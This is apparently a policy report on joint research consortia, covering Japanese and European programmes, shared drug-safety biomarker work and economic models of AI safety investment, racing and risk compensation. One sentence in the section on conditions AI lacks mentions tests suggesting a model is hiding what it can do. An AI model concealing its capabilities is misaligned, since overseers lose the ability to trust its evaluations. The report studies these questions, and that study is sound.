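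The 1998 estimate for patents falls only slightly in the stricter comparison, but it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Branstetter and Sakakibara also used a method meant to remove the influence of a firm's research strength on how many consortia it joins. This gave an effect of about 5% per consortium, compared with 4.6% from a simpler estimate with similar controls. The stricter comparison does not support the estimate for research spending. Firms in many consortia spent more, but a given firm did not spend noticeably more when it joined another.

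As with SEMATECH, comparing a firm with itself removes only its lasting advantages, so a consortium would get too much credit if MITI invited a firm just as it was expanding in a field. Branstetter and Sakakibara learned from interviews that firms often ran parallel private programmes when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising. They could not measure this spending, so some of the extra patents may have come from extra private research. That would fit the work on absorptive capacity, but it would mean that the consortium raised research productivity by less than estimated.

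Governments choose promising fields as well as strong firms. By the eighth year, non-members' patents in the consortia's fields had more than doubled. These fields may have grown anyway, or the consortia's results may have spread to non-members. If the results did spread, comparing members with non-members understates the total benefit.

Members' lead over non-members shrank towards the eighth year, as many of the consortia were ending, and then grew again. Before 1990, patents directly from joint research often had to go to the consortium instead of the firm, so Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members held back useful discoveries until the project was over. Firms may also have needed those years to develop the results in their own laboratories.

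Selection also affects which industries form consortia. *Formation of R&D consortia* (Sakakibara, 2002) studied 312 Japanese firms and found that they joined more often in industries where competition was weak and where firms had trouble keeping the benefits of research to themselves. In theory, cooperation should work under those same conditions, so the average effect among actual members probably overstates what a consortium would do in a fiercely competitive industry.

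A later study of Japanese robotics by Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura found a larger effect. Firms became 13% more productive in robot research after taking part in government projects, according to ITIF's *Japanese Firms Increased Their Productivity in Robot Technology R&D After Cooperative Research* (2019). Robotics is a single field that the government had backed since 1983, so it may not be typical of consortia in general.

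### Which Japanese consortia did best

The 2002 study also asked what the more successful consortia had in common. To estimate how much members could learn from one another, Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar their patents were. If firm A has a₁ patents in the first field, a₂ in the second and so on, and firm B has b₁, b₂ and so on, their technological closeness is

T = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √[(a₁² + a₂² + …)(b₁² + b₂² + …)]

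Suppose A has 30 patents in optics and 40 in chips, and B has 40 in optics and 30 in chips. Their closeness is 0.96. If all of B's patents were in chemicals, their closeness would be 0. The average across the consortia was 0.47.

They measured competition as the share of a firm's product markets where another consortium member also competed, using data on 591 markets. For a smaller group of consortia, research managers also rated, in a survey, how basic the research was and how centrally the consortium ran it. The table converts their estimates into the effect of a typical difference between consortia (one standard deviation). All the estimates come from comparing the same firm's results in different consortia.

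| Feature of the consortium | Approximate effect on a member's patents in the field |
|---|---|
| Members' technologies are closer | +14% |
| Members compete in more of the same markets | −8% |
| Research is more basic | +33% |
| Organisation is more centralised | +6%, not statistically significant |

The first result agrees with the prediction that cooperation does more good when spillovers are large. It does not test the one-half threshold in the 1988 model, because nobody knows what value of β corresponds to a closeness of 0.47. The threshold also concerns how much research firms do, while patents measure the output of that research. Close technologies could help simply because members understand one another's work more easily.

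The result for competition fits Katz's predictions, but it is the weakest of the three main findings. In the strictest comparison, which also controls for anything all members of a consortium have in common, the estimate stays about the same but is no longer statistically significant. In the smaller group with survey data, it turns positive but is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that they may have measured competition less accurately than technology.

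The finding on basic research also agrees with Katz. The evidence for it is fairly strong, but it relies on the opinions of managers whose projects had ended or nearly ended, and who might have remembered successful projects as more ambitious. The Fifth Generation project also shows that basic research can go badly in a consortium.

A consortium's budget had surprisingly little effect on its members' patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this as a sign that the choice of members and topic matters more than money, but they had to assume that each consortium divided its budget equally among members and years. Errors in the resulting figures could hide a real effect of spending.

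### Members from one industry or several

Sakakibara's 1999 study re-examined research spending and reached a different conclusion from the 1998 study. It followed 155 firms for up to six years before and after they joined their first consortium, along with 112 non-members from the same industries. It compared each firm's spending over time, controlling for sales, government subsidies and general trends.

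On average, joining a consortium was associated with a 23% rise in a firm's research spending, but the change varied with the mix of members. Spending fell by 34% when all the members came from one industry and rose by 38% when they came from very different industries.

Sakakibara explains the difference by absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge. Firms from different fields must do more research of their own to use each other's results, and they worry less about sharing because the other firm will find their results hard to use. Firms with similar knowledge can use each other's results easily and save money by dividing the work. In a numerical example that rates the difference in firms' knowledge from 0 to 1, an agreement to share knowledge raises research spending only when the difference is above 0.9. The agreement lowers production costs when the difference is 0.75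 or more, because firms can get better results from shared knowledge even when they spend less on research.

This also helps reconcile the two findings about similarity. Closely related firms may spend less and still produce more patents because they no longer repeat one another's work. Research spending fell in single-industry consortia, as it probably did among SEMATECH's members. Frontier AI developers would also be closely related firms.

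The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful, because 23% is a large change in a company's whole research budget for one joint project to cause, and the 1998 study found almost no change in spending as firms joined additional consortia. Joining a first consortium may affect spending more than joining a fifth, but firms may also have joined their first when they were already expanding their research. The difference between single-industry and mixed consortia is more informative than the average, because it is harder to explain by firms' general tendency to join during an expansion.

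### Precompetitive and market-oriented programmes in Europe

European governments responded to Japan mainly with precompetitive research. Britain's Alvey programme began in 1983 and supported about 200 joint projects in information technology. Its budget was £350 million, of which £200 million was public money. Ray, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that it met many of its research goals and built lasting links between companies and universities. But British firms lost market share during the programme, and several large ones came under foreign ownership.

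The cooperation itself caused some of Alvey's problems. Its organisers expected partners to share knowledge, unlike in most of MITI's earlier computer projects. They also gave partners no money until they had agreed who would own the results, and long negotiations over this delayed the start of many projects. Once a project was under way, a firm that wanted to change direction needed the consent of its partners and the government.

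The European Community took a similar approach in its multi-year Framework Programmes, which have funded joint research since 1984. ESPRIT, the main programme for information technology, covered chips, software, computer-integrated manufacturing and systems for offices and homes. ESPRIT had no formal way to link projects to what users wanted. Participating companies mostly reported gains in general know-how and more ambitious research goals.

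EUREKA, which began in 1985, was meant to stay closer to the market. Its largest project at one time was JESSI, a chip programme that ran from 1989 to 1996. According to Sigurdson, the firms and research institutes paid half the cost, national governments 40% and the European Commission 10%. JESSI produced new memory chips, testing equipment and a precise machine for printing circuits. But Philips withdrew from most of the programme for financial reasons, and the other members expelled ICL from key projects after Fujitsu of Japan bought the company.

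Europe's share of the world chip market fell during the first half of the 1990s, and Sigurdson doubts that JESSI justified its cost. Chip sales may be too narrow a measure of a consortium's success, since Japan's chip project seems to have helped equipment makers at least as much as its own members. The Dutch company ASML later competed for world leadership in circuit-printing machines, although Sigurdson does not credit JESSI with this.

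*Research Joint Ventures and Firm Level Performance* (Benfratello and Sembenelli, 2002) compared EUREKA with the Framework Programmes, using the accounts of firms that took part in them during the 1990s. EUREKA participants became more productive and earned higher margins over their costs, while Framework Programme participants showed no significant change.

The European and Japanese studies measured different things, so the European result doesn't necessarily contradict the Japanese finding that basic research works best. A discovery can lead to patents long before it affects a company's accounts, and much of the benefit may go to firms that were never members. The European result is therefore weak evidence that precompetitive research fails.

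It is also only moderate evidence that EUREKA works. A firm with a nearly finished product and a good chance of selling it has good reason to choose EUREKA, and its productivity might have risen anyway. Higher margins are also ambiguous, since they could come from lower costs or higher prices. Comparing funded projects with applications that only just missed funding would deal better with selection, since the firms would be similar and equally keen to take part. That comparison would still leave out the benefits to outsiders, which are the main reason to spend public money on precompetitive research.

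## Shared safety science in the pharmaceutical industry

Most of the consortia discussed so far tried to make products cheaper or better. Several in the pharmaceutical industry work only on safety, which makes them a closer precedent for pooled AI safety research. Their members compete to sell medicines but share methods for testing whether a drug damages the kidneys, liver or heart.

### Why rivals share toxicity tests

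Before testing a new drug in people, a company gives it to animals and examines their organs under a microscope. Doctors running a human trial can't usually examine patients' organs this way, so they rely on biomarkers, measurable signs of injury in blood or urine. The standard kidney biomarkers often don't reveal damage until the kidney has lost much of its function. Connor, Roberts and Tong (2024), in *Drug-induced kidney injury*, attribute 8% of drug failures before human trials and 9% of failures during them to kidney damage.

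Poor biomarkers also lead companies to abandon some good drugs. The National Academies' *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) reports that only 40 to 60% of harmful findings in animals predict harm in people. Companies therefore drop compounds that might have been safe, or whose risks doctors could have managed with better monitoring.

Proving that a new biomarker works may cost more than it would save any one company, but companies can split the cost because they can all use the result. Business stealing is also limited, because a better kidney test for one company's arthritis drug takes no sales from another company's cancer drug. In the models, cooperation is the better choice under these conditions.

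A company also gains less from keeping a test secret than from keeping a cheaper production method secret, because a regulator has to trust the test before the company can rely on it. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced the first of these consortia, it said that companies' in-house safety tests were of limited value to the agency because no independent party had validated them, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006).

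Qualification is a regulator's acceptance of a method for a stated purpose, known as its context of use. Drug developers then know that the regulator will accept the method when they use it for that purpose. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015) contrasts qualification with drug approval, where one company gets the profits. A qualified biomarker helps every developer, so regulators can advise on the studies while still judging the results independently.

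### Seven kidney biomarkers in rats

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began in March 2006. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit that the FDA helped found a year earlier, runs it. The announcement named eight drug companies, including Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The consortium had 16 companies by the time of its first results, according to C-Path, and 18 corporate members according to Clinical Leader (2011). Members pay a fee and contribute research, and the FDA provides a grant.

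Under the original plan, each company would describe its tests to the others, and another member would then try to reproduce the results. C-Path would summarise the findings for the FDA. The kidney group considered 22 biomarkers and submitted data on seven in 2007, all from rats. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) lists what each laboratory contributed.

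| | Merck | Novartis | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds known to damage kidneys | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Comparison compounds that don't | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| New biomarkers measured | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1 |

The companies first agreed on terms for describing kidney damage and a scale for grading it from 0 to 5. They then scored each biomarker on how well it separated injured rats from healthy ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen healthy one, so a perfect biomarker scores 1 and one no better than guessing scores 0.5. Six of the seven biomarkers beat at least one of the two standard blood tests for some type of kidney damage, and the seventh still added information.

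The members did much less cross-checking than they had planned. Only the KIM-1 data came from more than one laboratory, and the three laboratories had only two test compounds in common, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. Blank and colleagues also wanted the pathologists to grade the damage without knowing which rats had received which treatment.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) nevertheless announced in May 2008 that they had accepted all seven biomarkers, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Japan's regulator followed in 2010. The FDA let companies use the biomarkers in rat studies alongside the standard tests, but not as the main way to monitor people's kidneys or decide when to stop increasing a dose.

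The FDA advised the consortium, supplied some of the data and judged the result, and the US government provides 56% of C-Path's funding. These ties could have made the FDA too lenient, although the limits it set suggest otherwise. The arrangement carries little risk of the kind of collusion that the European carmakers admitted to, because any company can still use a better test.

### From rats to people

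Human trials proved much harder. In 2011 the consortium joined the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health in a four-year, $4 million project to test kidney biomarkers in people. The partners submitted their evidence in July 2015. They proposed combining six urine biomarkers into one index,

I = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f₆)^(1/6)

where each f is a biomarker's level after treatment divided by its level before. If two biomarkers quadruple and the other four stay the same, the index is about 1.6. Researchers then average the index over everyone who received the same dose.

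*Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* (Blank and Thompson, 2016) describes data from two sources. In a study of healthy volunteers, 76 people provided usable samples. A trial in patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, provided 39 patients, 13 of whom developed kidney injury after treatment with cisplatin.

The index didn't clearly separate the injured patients from the others. The patients as a group were also outside the healthy range before treatment. Blank and Thompson still recommended a limited use, in which a high index would mean only that a group differed from healthy volunteers and needed investigation. They recommended this partly because researchers would keep running the standard tests, so the extra risk was small.

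The FDA qualified the index in 2018, its first qualification of a safety biomarker for human trials. The index can help detect kidney injury in groups of healthy volunteers when researchers already suspect that a drug might harm the kidneys, but it is not for monitoring individuals. According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, the partners submitted a plan in September 2022 to qualify a panel for people with normal kidney function, and the FDA accepted the plan in December 2024. They still have to submit the full evidence.

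The liver biomarker GLDH took even longer. It comes mainly from the liver, while the standard liver tests also react to muscle damage and can give false alarms in people with muscular dystrophy. The EMA encouraged further work on GLDH in 2017. The FDA received the full evidence in December 2023 and qualified the biomarker in November 2025, according to its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025). A lead researcher quoted by C-Path (2025) said that more than ten years had passed since the first study.

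Sauer and colleagues attribute the delays to regulators' rising expectations after 2008 and the lack of a written standard for how much evidence was enough. Companies that used the new biomarkers in their own trials also kept the data to themselves, because they feared losing a competitive advantage and facing legal liability if a drug proved harmful. Even companies that willingly shared a test often withheld this evidence of how well it worked.

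The regulators responded to the first problem in 2014 with letters of support, which encourage companies to use a promising biomarker before it qualifies. The consortium addressed the second by setting up a shared repository after a workshop in 2022. C-Path's *International 2022 Drug-induced Kidney Injury Biomarker Workshop Proceedings* (2025) lists the remaining obstacles, including incompatible measurement methods and consent forms that don't allow sharing. Pfizer said it would contribute three datasets, but only after publishing them.

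C-Path now lists only five member companies, and two of them, Roche and Genentech, belong to the same group. It isn't clear why so many left. Some may have got what they wanted, and others may have tired of the delays. They may also have been free riding, since any company can use a qualified biomarker without joining.

### Two other ways to share

The European eTOX project collected the results of old animal studies from 13 companies to help predict a new compound's toxicity from its chemistry. It began in 2010, and extra funding later extended it to seven years, with a planned total of €18.7 million. Companies had rarely published these studies, partly because a failed compound can reveal what they are working on. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* notes that the reports were sometimes hard to find even inside the company that owned them.

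The companies gave their data to Lhasa Limited, a British charity with long experience of handling confidential chemical data, which acted as a trusted intermediary, or "honest broker". Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014) describe four levels of access in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*.

| Type of data | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Shared, not confidential | Everyone in the project |
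| Shared, confidential | The owner and Lhasa, plus researchers who sign a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| In-house | Only the owner, who can use it to check the project's predictions |

By April 2014 the companies had contributed data from 3,970 reports, and the version open to all project members covered 1,214 compounds. For 477 of these compounds, the database included the test results but not the chemical structure. Withholding the structure protects the compound's owner but makes the results much less useful, because companies assess whether a new compound is risky by looking for earlier ones with a similar structure.

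Preparing the data was slow because most reports were on paper or in scanned files, company lawyers had to clear them, and staff then had to extract the results by hand. The companies had also used many different terms for the same findings. By 2014 the project had matched 98% of the terms for organs to a common vocabulary, but only 67% of those for tissue damage. Several companies were already using the database to compare new compounds with old ones.

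A successor project, eTRANSAFE, began in 2017 and set out to link animal findings with results from human trials. That addresses a weakness of eTOX, since a database of animal studies can't show which findings also occur in people.

The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium shares data on patients instead of compounds. It looks for genetic variants that make some people react badly to a drug. These reactions are often so rare that a single company would see too few cases to study. According to *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine‐Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*, its funders have included nine drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity.

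Outside researchers can apply to a committee for the data. *Genome Wide Analysis of Drug-Induced Torsades de Pointes* combined 54 of the consortium's cases of a dangerous heart rhythm with 210 from another network, and found no common genetic variants with a large effect. That result can save other researchers from repeating the search. *Machine Learning to Identify Interaction of Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms as a Risk Factor* used the consortium's cases to study long-lasting liver injury.

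This design avoids much of the secrecy that held back the other two. The patients had taken drugs already in use, so the data revealed little about what any company was developing.

### Evidence of results

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium has produced tests that regulators accept. Its members have shared data from more than 90 animal studies and more than ten human ones. There is some evidence that companies use the tests. *Qualified kidney injury biomarkers demonstrate value during early clinical drug development* (Ravindra, Fader and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pfizer used the kidney panel in early trials of two drug candidates. C-Path (2026) announced a paper that gives examples from several companies and found that more registered trials had adopted the biomarkers since 2018. Employees of C-Path and the member companies wrote that paper, and successful examples don't show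 how often the biomarkers change a decision.

None of these accounts compares trial failures or development costs with and without the shared tests. The number of failures could also be a misleading measure. If kidney damage causes 9% of failures in human trials, even a perfect kidney test could affect only that 9%. Some of those drugs would still fail, but earlier, when the company had spent less and fewer people had taken them. A better measure would be how much money and how many patients companies commit to drugs that later prove toxic, and how many safe drugs the tests keep companies from dropping.

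The strongest claim about patients comes from another consortium, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI). It tested whether laboratory and animal studies could predict the same dangerous heart rhythm, and its results supported an international guideline on testing. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)* reports that unexpected cases from approved drugs have since been "largely eliminated". It is unclear how much of this the guideline caused, because regulators introduced a companion guideline on human trials at about the same time, and companies may also have abandoned any compound that looked risky, including some safe ones.

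The effect on members' own safety spending is also uncertain. The companies had developed many of their tests before the consortium began, so sharing them doesn't show that the consortium increased research. The joint human studies are better evidence of additional research, because a company acting alone would have had little reason to pay for them. The kidney project was a small addition, though, at about $1 million a year.

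### Conditions that AI lacks

The largest difference is that no regulator qualifies AI safety tests in this way. A drug company that helps validate a biomarker knows that the FDA will accept it for the agreed purpose. An AI developer that helps validate a test for dangerous capabilities has no such assurance, so it has less reason to pay for the work or reveal its own test. A regulator could also check whether a shared test is good enough, as the FDA did when it narrowed the consortium's request.

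AI researchers also lack an agreed measure of many of the harms they want to prevent. The kidney group could compare each biomarker with damage that pathologists had seen and graded. Experts can similarly judge whether a model's instructions for a known cyberattack work. But if a test suggests that a model is hiding what it can do, researchers have no comparable way to check whether the test is right.

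Even with a regulator and an agreed measure, a ten-year process would be too slow for AI. A test that works on today's models may also fail on their successors, whereas kidneys work much the same way from one decade to the next. AI developers would probably need quick, provisional approval, closer to a letter of support than to full qualification, and would have to repeat the validation as models changed.

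A trusted intermediary would be easier to copy, because it mainly needs contracts, secure computers and the members' confidence. It could hold records of failed safety tests and let researchers use them to build better tests without learning whose model had failed. Developers would still have to decide how much to withhold. They might most want to protect the details of how a model was trained, but other researchers might need those details to explain the failure, as with the chemical structures missing from eTOX.

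## What changes when the research is about AI safety

Research that cuts production costs affects the firm that does it, its rivals and their customers. Safety research lowers the chance of an accident, so its value depends on who the accident would have hurt. The company responsible may lose customers to a safer rival. The whole industry may suffer, for example if the public stops trusting AI or governments rush to impose strict rules. Much of the damage may fall on people who neither buy nor sell AI, and no company has a financial reason to consider their losses.

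*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, was an early description of the problem this creates between companies. It built on a 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). In that model, safety slows a developer down, the fastest developer wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each developer cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, and its rivals respond by cutting theirs.

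Askell and colleagues compare a company's payoffs when both companies take care (a), only it does (b), only its rival does (c) and neither does (d). If it thinks its rival will take care with probability p, then taking care pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if both it and its rival take care, 0 if only it does, 8 if only its rival does, and 4 if neither does. The company will take care only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will. A fine of 2 for carelessness lowers the last two payoffs to 6 and 2, and the company then needs to be only 33% sure. Joint research can raise the company's confidence in its rival, because companies that work together see more of what the others are doing. This doesn't settle how much safety research they would choose to do.

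### An illustrative model

The small model below applies the 1988 comparison of separate and joint budgets to safety. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented.

Two firms do safety research s_i and s_j, at a cost of γs²/2 each. Firm i's effective safety is S_i = s_i + βs_j, and its payoff is

vS_i − θS_j + λ(S_i + S_j) − γs_i²/2

A firm gains v from each unit of its own effective safety, through new customers or fewer damages claims, for example. It loses θ, the business-stealing effect, when its rival becomes one unit safer. It also gains λ from each unit of effective safety anywhere in the industry, because common harm becomes less likely.

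One more unit of s_i raises S_i by 1 and S_j by β. A firm acting alone therefore chooses

s_alone = [v − θβ + λ(1 + β)] / γ

The same unit changes the rival's payoff by βv through leaked results, by −θ through stronger competition and by λ(1 + β) through less common harm. Firms that choose jointly count these effects too, so

s_joint = s_alone + [βv − θ + λ(1 + β)] / γ

Joint choice therefore raises effort only if βv − θ + λ(1 + β) is positive. Take v = 10, θ = 6, β = 0.2 and γ = 1. Without common harm (λ = 0), the expression equals −4, and joint budgets cut each firm's effort from 8.8 to 4.8. If λ is 5, the expression equals 2, and joint budgets raise each firm's effort from 14.8 to 16.8. Joint budgets raise effort once λ exceeds about 3.3.

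The next table adds agreements to share all results, which raise β to 1.

| Arrangement | Effort per firm, λ = 0 | Effective safety per firm, λ = 0 | Effort per firm, λ = 5 | Effective safety per firm, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, no sharing | 8.8 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Joint budgets, no sharing | 4.8 | 5.8 | 16.8 | 20.2 |
| Separate budgets, full sharing | 4.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
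| Joint budgets, full sharing | 8.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 56.0 |

Sharing with separate budgets lowers effective safety when there is no common harm. When λ is 5, it raises effective safety by 58%, even though each laboratory does slightly less work. As in the cost-reduction model, these figures make sharing look better than it is if the laboratories would have repeated one another's work.

### Harm to outsiders

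Now suppose that people outside the industry gain 20 from each unit of effective safety at either firm. With λ at 5 and no sharing agreement, the best effort for society is 40.8 per firm. Setting budgets jointly raises effort only from 14.8 to 16.8, because the two firms still ignore the gains to outsiders.

Liability raises effort much more in this example. If each firm had to compensate outsiders in full for harm from its own systems, v would rise from 10 to 30. Each firm would then choose 34.8 on its own, and with joint budgets they would reach 40.8. Liability also makes cooperation more likely to raise effort, because it increases v without increasing θ.

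A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the worst accidents. They add that some harms, such as reduced trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. Compulsory insurance is one response. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that if the insurer were a mutual, owned by the AI companies it covers, this requirement would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research.

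Full liability can also be too strict when the decision is whether to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, measure everything relative to the firm's profit from a safe product. If customers gain C and an unsafe product does total harm D, a single firm's incentives match society's when its liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose C is 1, D is 100 and the product has a 1% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it is worth 1.98 to the firm and its customers together, against an expected harm of 1. A firm liable for all the harm would expect to gain 0.99 and lose 1, so it would hold back a worthwhile product. If its liability were 50, it would expect to lose only 0.5 and would release the product.

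### What evidence would indicate each parameter

Nobody has measured these parameters for frontier AI, but each should have observable effects. If v is high, customers should pay more for systems that do well in independent safety tests, or switch to them. Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers could judge the safety of complex models, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that customers may put features and performance first. How much safety affects customers' choices probably varies by product. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but wasn't safe.

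Estimating θ requires knowing where a safer developer's new customers came from. If they left a rival, θ is close to v. If they are hospitals or banks that previously thought AI too risky to use, θ is much lower.

The useful evidence about β is how quickly rivals reproduce a developer's safety method and how well it works on their models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts large spillovers because safety research mostly produces intangible assets, such as algorithms, and these leak more than other assets.

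Accidents would be the best evidence on the size of λ, the common harm. In the model, when one firm's effective safety falls by a unit, that firm loses v + λ and its rival's payoff changes by θ − λ. If an accident at one developer sends customers to the others, business stealing (θ) is larger than common harm. If the others lose sales, pay more for insurance or face new restrictions, common harm is larger, and joint budgets would raise effort however much research spills over. Joint budgets can raise effort even when rivals profit slightly from an accident. With λ at 5 and θ at 6, a rival gains 1 from a one-unit fall in the other firm's safety, but the leaked results from each unit of research are worth 3 to it.

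These values probably differ between kinds of accident. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice embarrasses one company and helps its competitors. A model that helps someone carry out a biological attack could lead to restrictions on all the companies. If the same developers set their research budgets jointly, they might therefore spend more on preventing catastrophic misuse and less on everyday reliability.

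### Rivalry and common disaster in recent models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a case close to the one without common harm. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents are costly for the agencies, and each can reduce its own accidents by paying for extra training. The agencies generally invest more in safety than they would if they chose their budgets to maximise the industry's profit, because safety lowers their costs and wins sales from rivals.

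The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of a safer model. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so for them Tsoy's result is closer to the usual underinvestment problem. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider and leaves out catastrophic risk, so it can't show how competing developers would behave.

Choi and colleagues model two companies that each decide whether to release a new system now or test it first. If only one system proves safe, its owner gets the whole market, so an accident at one company can help the other. When tests are good and early release brings a lasting advantage, both may release too soon, even though their combined profits would be higher if they waited. When tests are poor and the two systems are likely to have the same faults, each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

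Joint research could strengthen the incentive to release early. In Choi and colleagues' model, a race to release becomes more likely the more alike the systems are, because a head start matters most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe. The model doesn't include shared safety methods, but they could have the same effect if they made systems safe or unsafe together.

Other models assume a disaster that ruins everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all their future profits. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that they could avoid all risk by pacing themselves at 60% of full speed. Pacing would lower their profit growth by 4 percentage points, so both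 would be better off pacing if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 4% a year. Each could still gain by pulling ahead of the other. The paper finds that, of these two outcomes, only racing can occur at low risk, either can occur at intermediate risk, and only pacing can occur at high risk.

Harm that all firms would share can sustain restraint without an outside enforcer, but only if it is large enough and firms can see what their rivals are doing. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that stop development for good, and finds that somewhat faster detection can make an early stop less likely. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does, and with faster detection it loses little by continuing until it confirms that the rival has stopped.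 Detection has to be fast enough that a firm that stops first can expect its rival to respond promptly.

The prospect of a large shared harm may also fail to stop a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Firms put a larger share into speed when there are more of them, and above a certain number they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win.

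*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Sharing safety methods with a lagging company would not remove the pressure of being behind unless the methods also helped it catch up.

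### Safety gains spent on performance

More safety research doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because a company can use a safety improvement to build more powerful AI at the same risk as before. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in a 2022 model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. The general effect is called risk compensation. For example, drivers may take more risks when they feel protected by seat belts. Seat belts still save lives, but competition can make risk compensation much stronger.

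A simplified example, also invented, shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two companies compete for a prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner loses the prize if its system causes a disaster. The chance of a disaster is p/K, where p is the winning system's performance and K is the performance at which disaster is certain. Safety research raises K.

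When the companies are level, one that raises its performance, p, by 1% improves its chance of winning by about 0.5%. It stops raising p when a further 1% would also lower its chance of avoiding disaster by about 0.5%, which happens when p is one third of K. The risk of disaster is then one third, whatever K is. If shared research raises K from 120 to 180, both companies raise performance from 40 to 60, and the risk stays at one third.

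The result changes if companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the point beyond which they can't raise performance at a reasonable cost. In the table, the boundary is 60.

| K | Performance of companies that weigh the risk | Their risk | Risk for companies that ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 33% | 50% |
| 150 | 50 | 33% | 40% |
| 180 | 60 | 33% | 33% |
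| 240 | 60 | 25% | 25% |
| 360 | 60 | 17% | 17% |

Companies that ignore the risk are already going as fast as they can, so every safety improvement makes them safer. Companies that had been holding back use small improvements to go faster, and only large improvements reduce their risk. Small safety advances may therefore do the most good at the least careful companies, if those companies adopt them. However, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious ones give up profitable work on safety grounds.

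A safety gain is fully lost only if companies have room to raise performance, higher performance helps them win, and the safety method still works on more powerful systems. The model can even produce a rise in total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions. However, a safety breakthrough could lead to new technology that raises the limit on performance, and companies would then give up some of the safety gain for higher performance.

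Customers also benefit when companies use a safety gain to offer a better system at the same risk. Outsiders benefit less, since they may bear the risk without using the system. Safety progress can also make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms give up less growth by pacing themselves when safety research advances faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that this favours pacing, but that racing always remains a possible outcome, however close safety research comes to the maximum speed of development.

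A limit on speed would stop companies from using gains in safety to develop AI faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares such a limit with a requirement to do more safety research. In the paper's model, three developers race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each considers only its own share of the danger it adds. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

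| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Developers race, with 5% of computing power for safety | 75% |
| Developers race, with 25% for safety | 54% |
| One common rule on speed, with 5% for safety | 4% |

The common rule stretches the period to 69 months. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies means more than the percentages. That comparison also depends on Gan's assumptions about safety research. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns, so five times as much computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Extra months help a great deal because knowledge builds up with time. If safety research depended mainly on money and staff, a spending requirement would look better. But time does matter for research on existing models.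 *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

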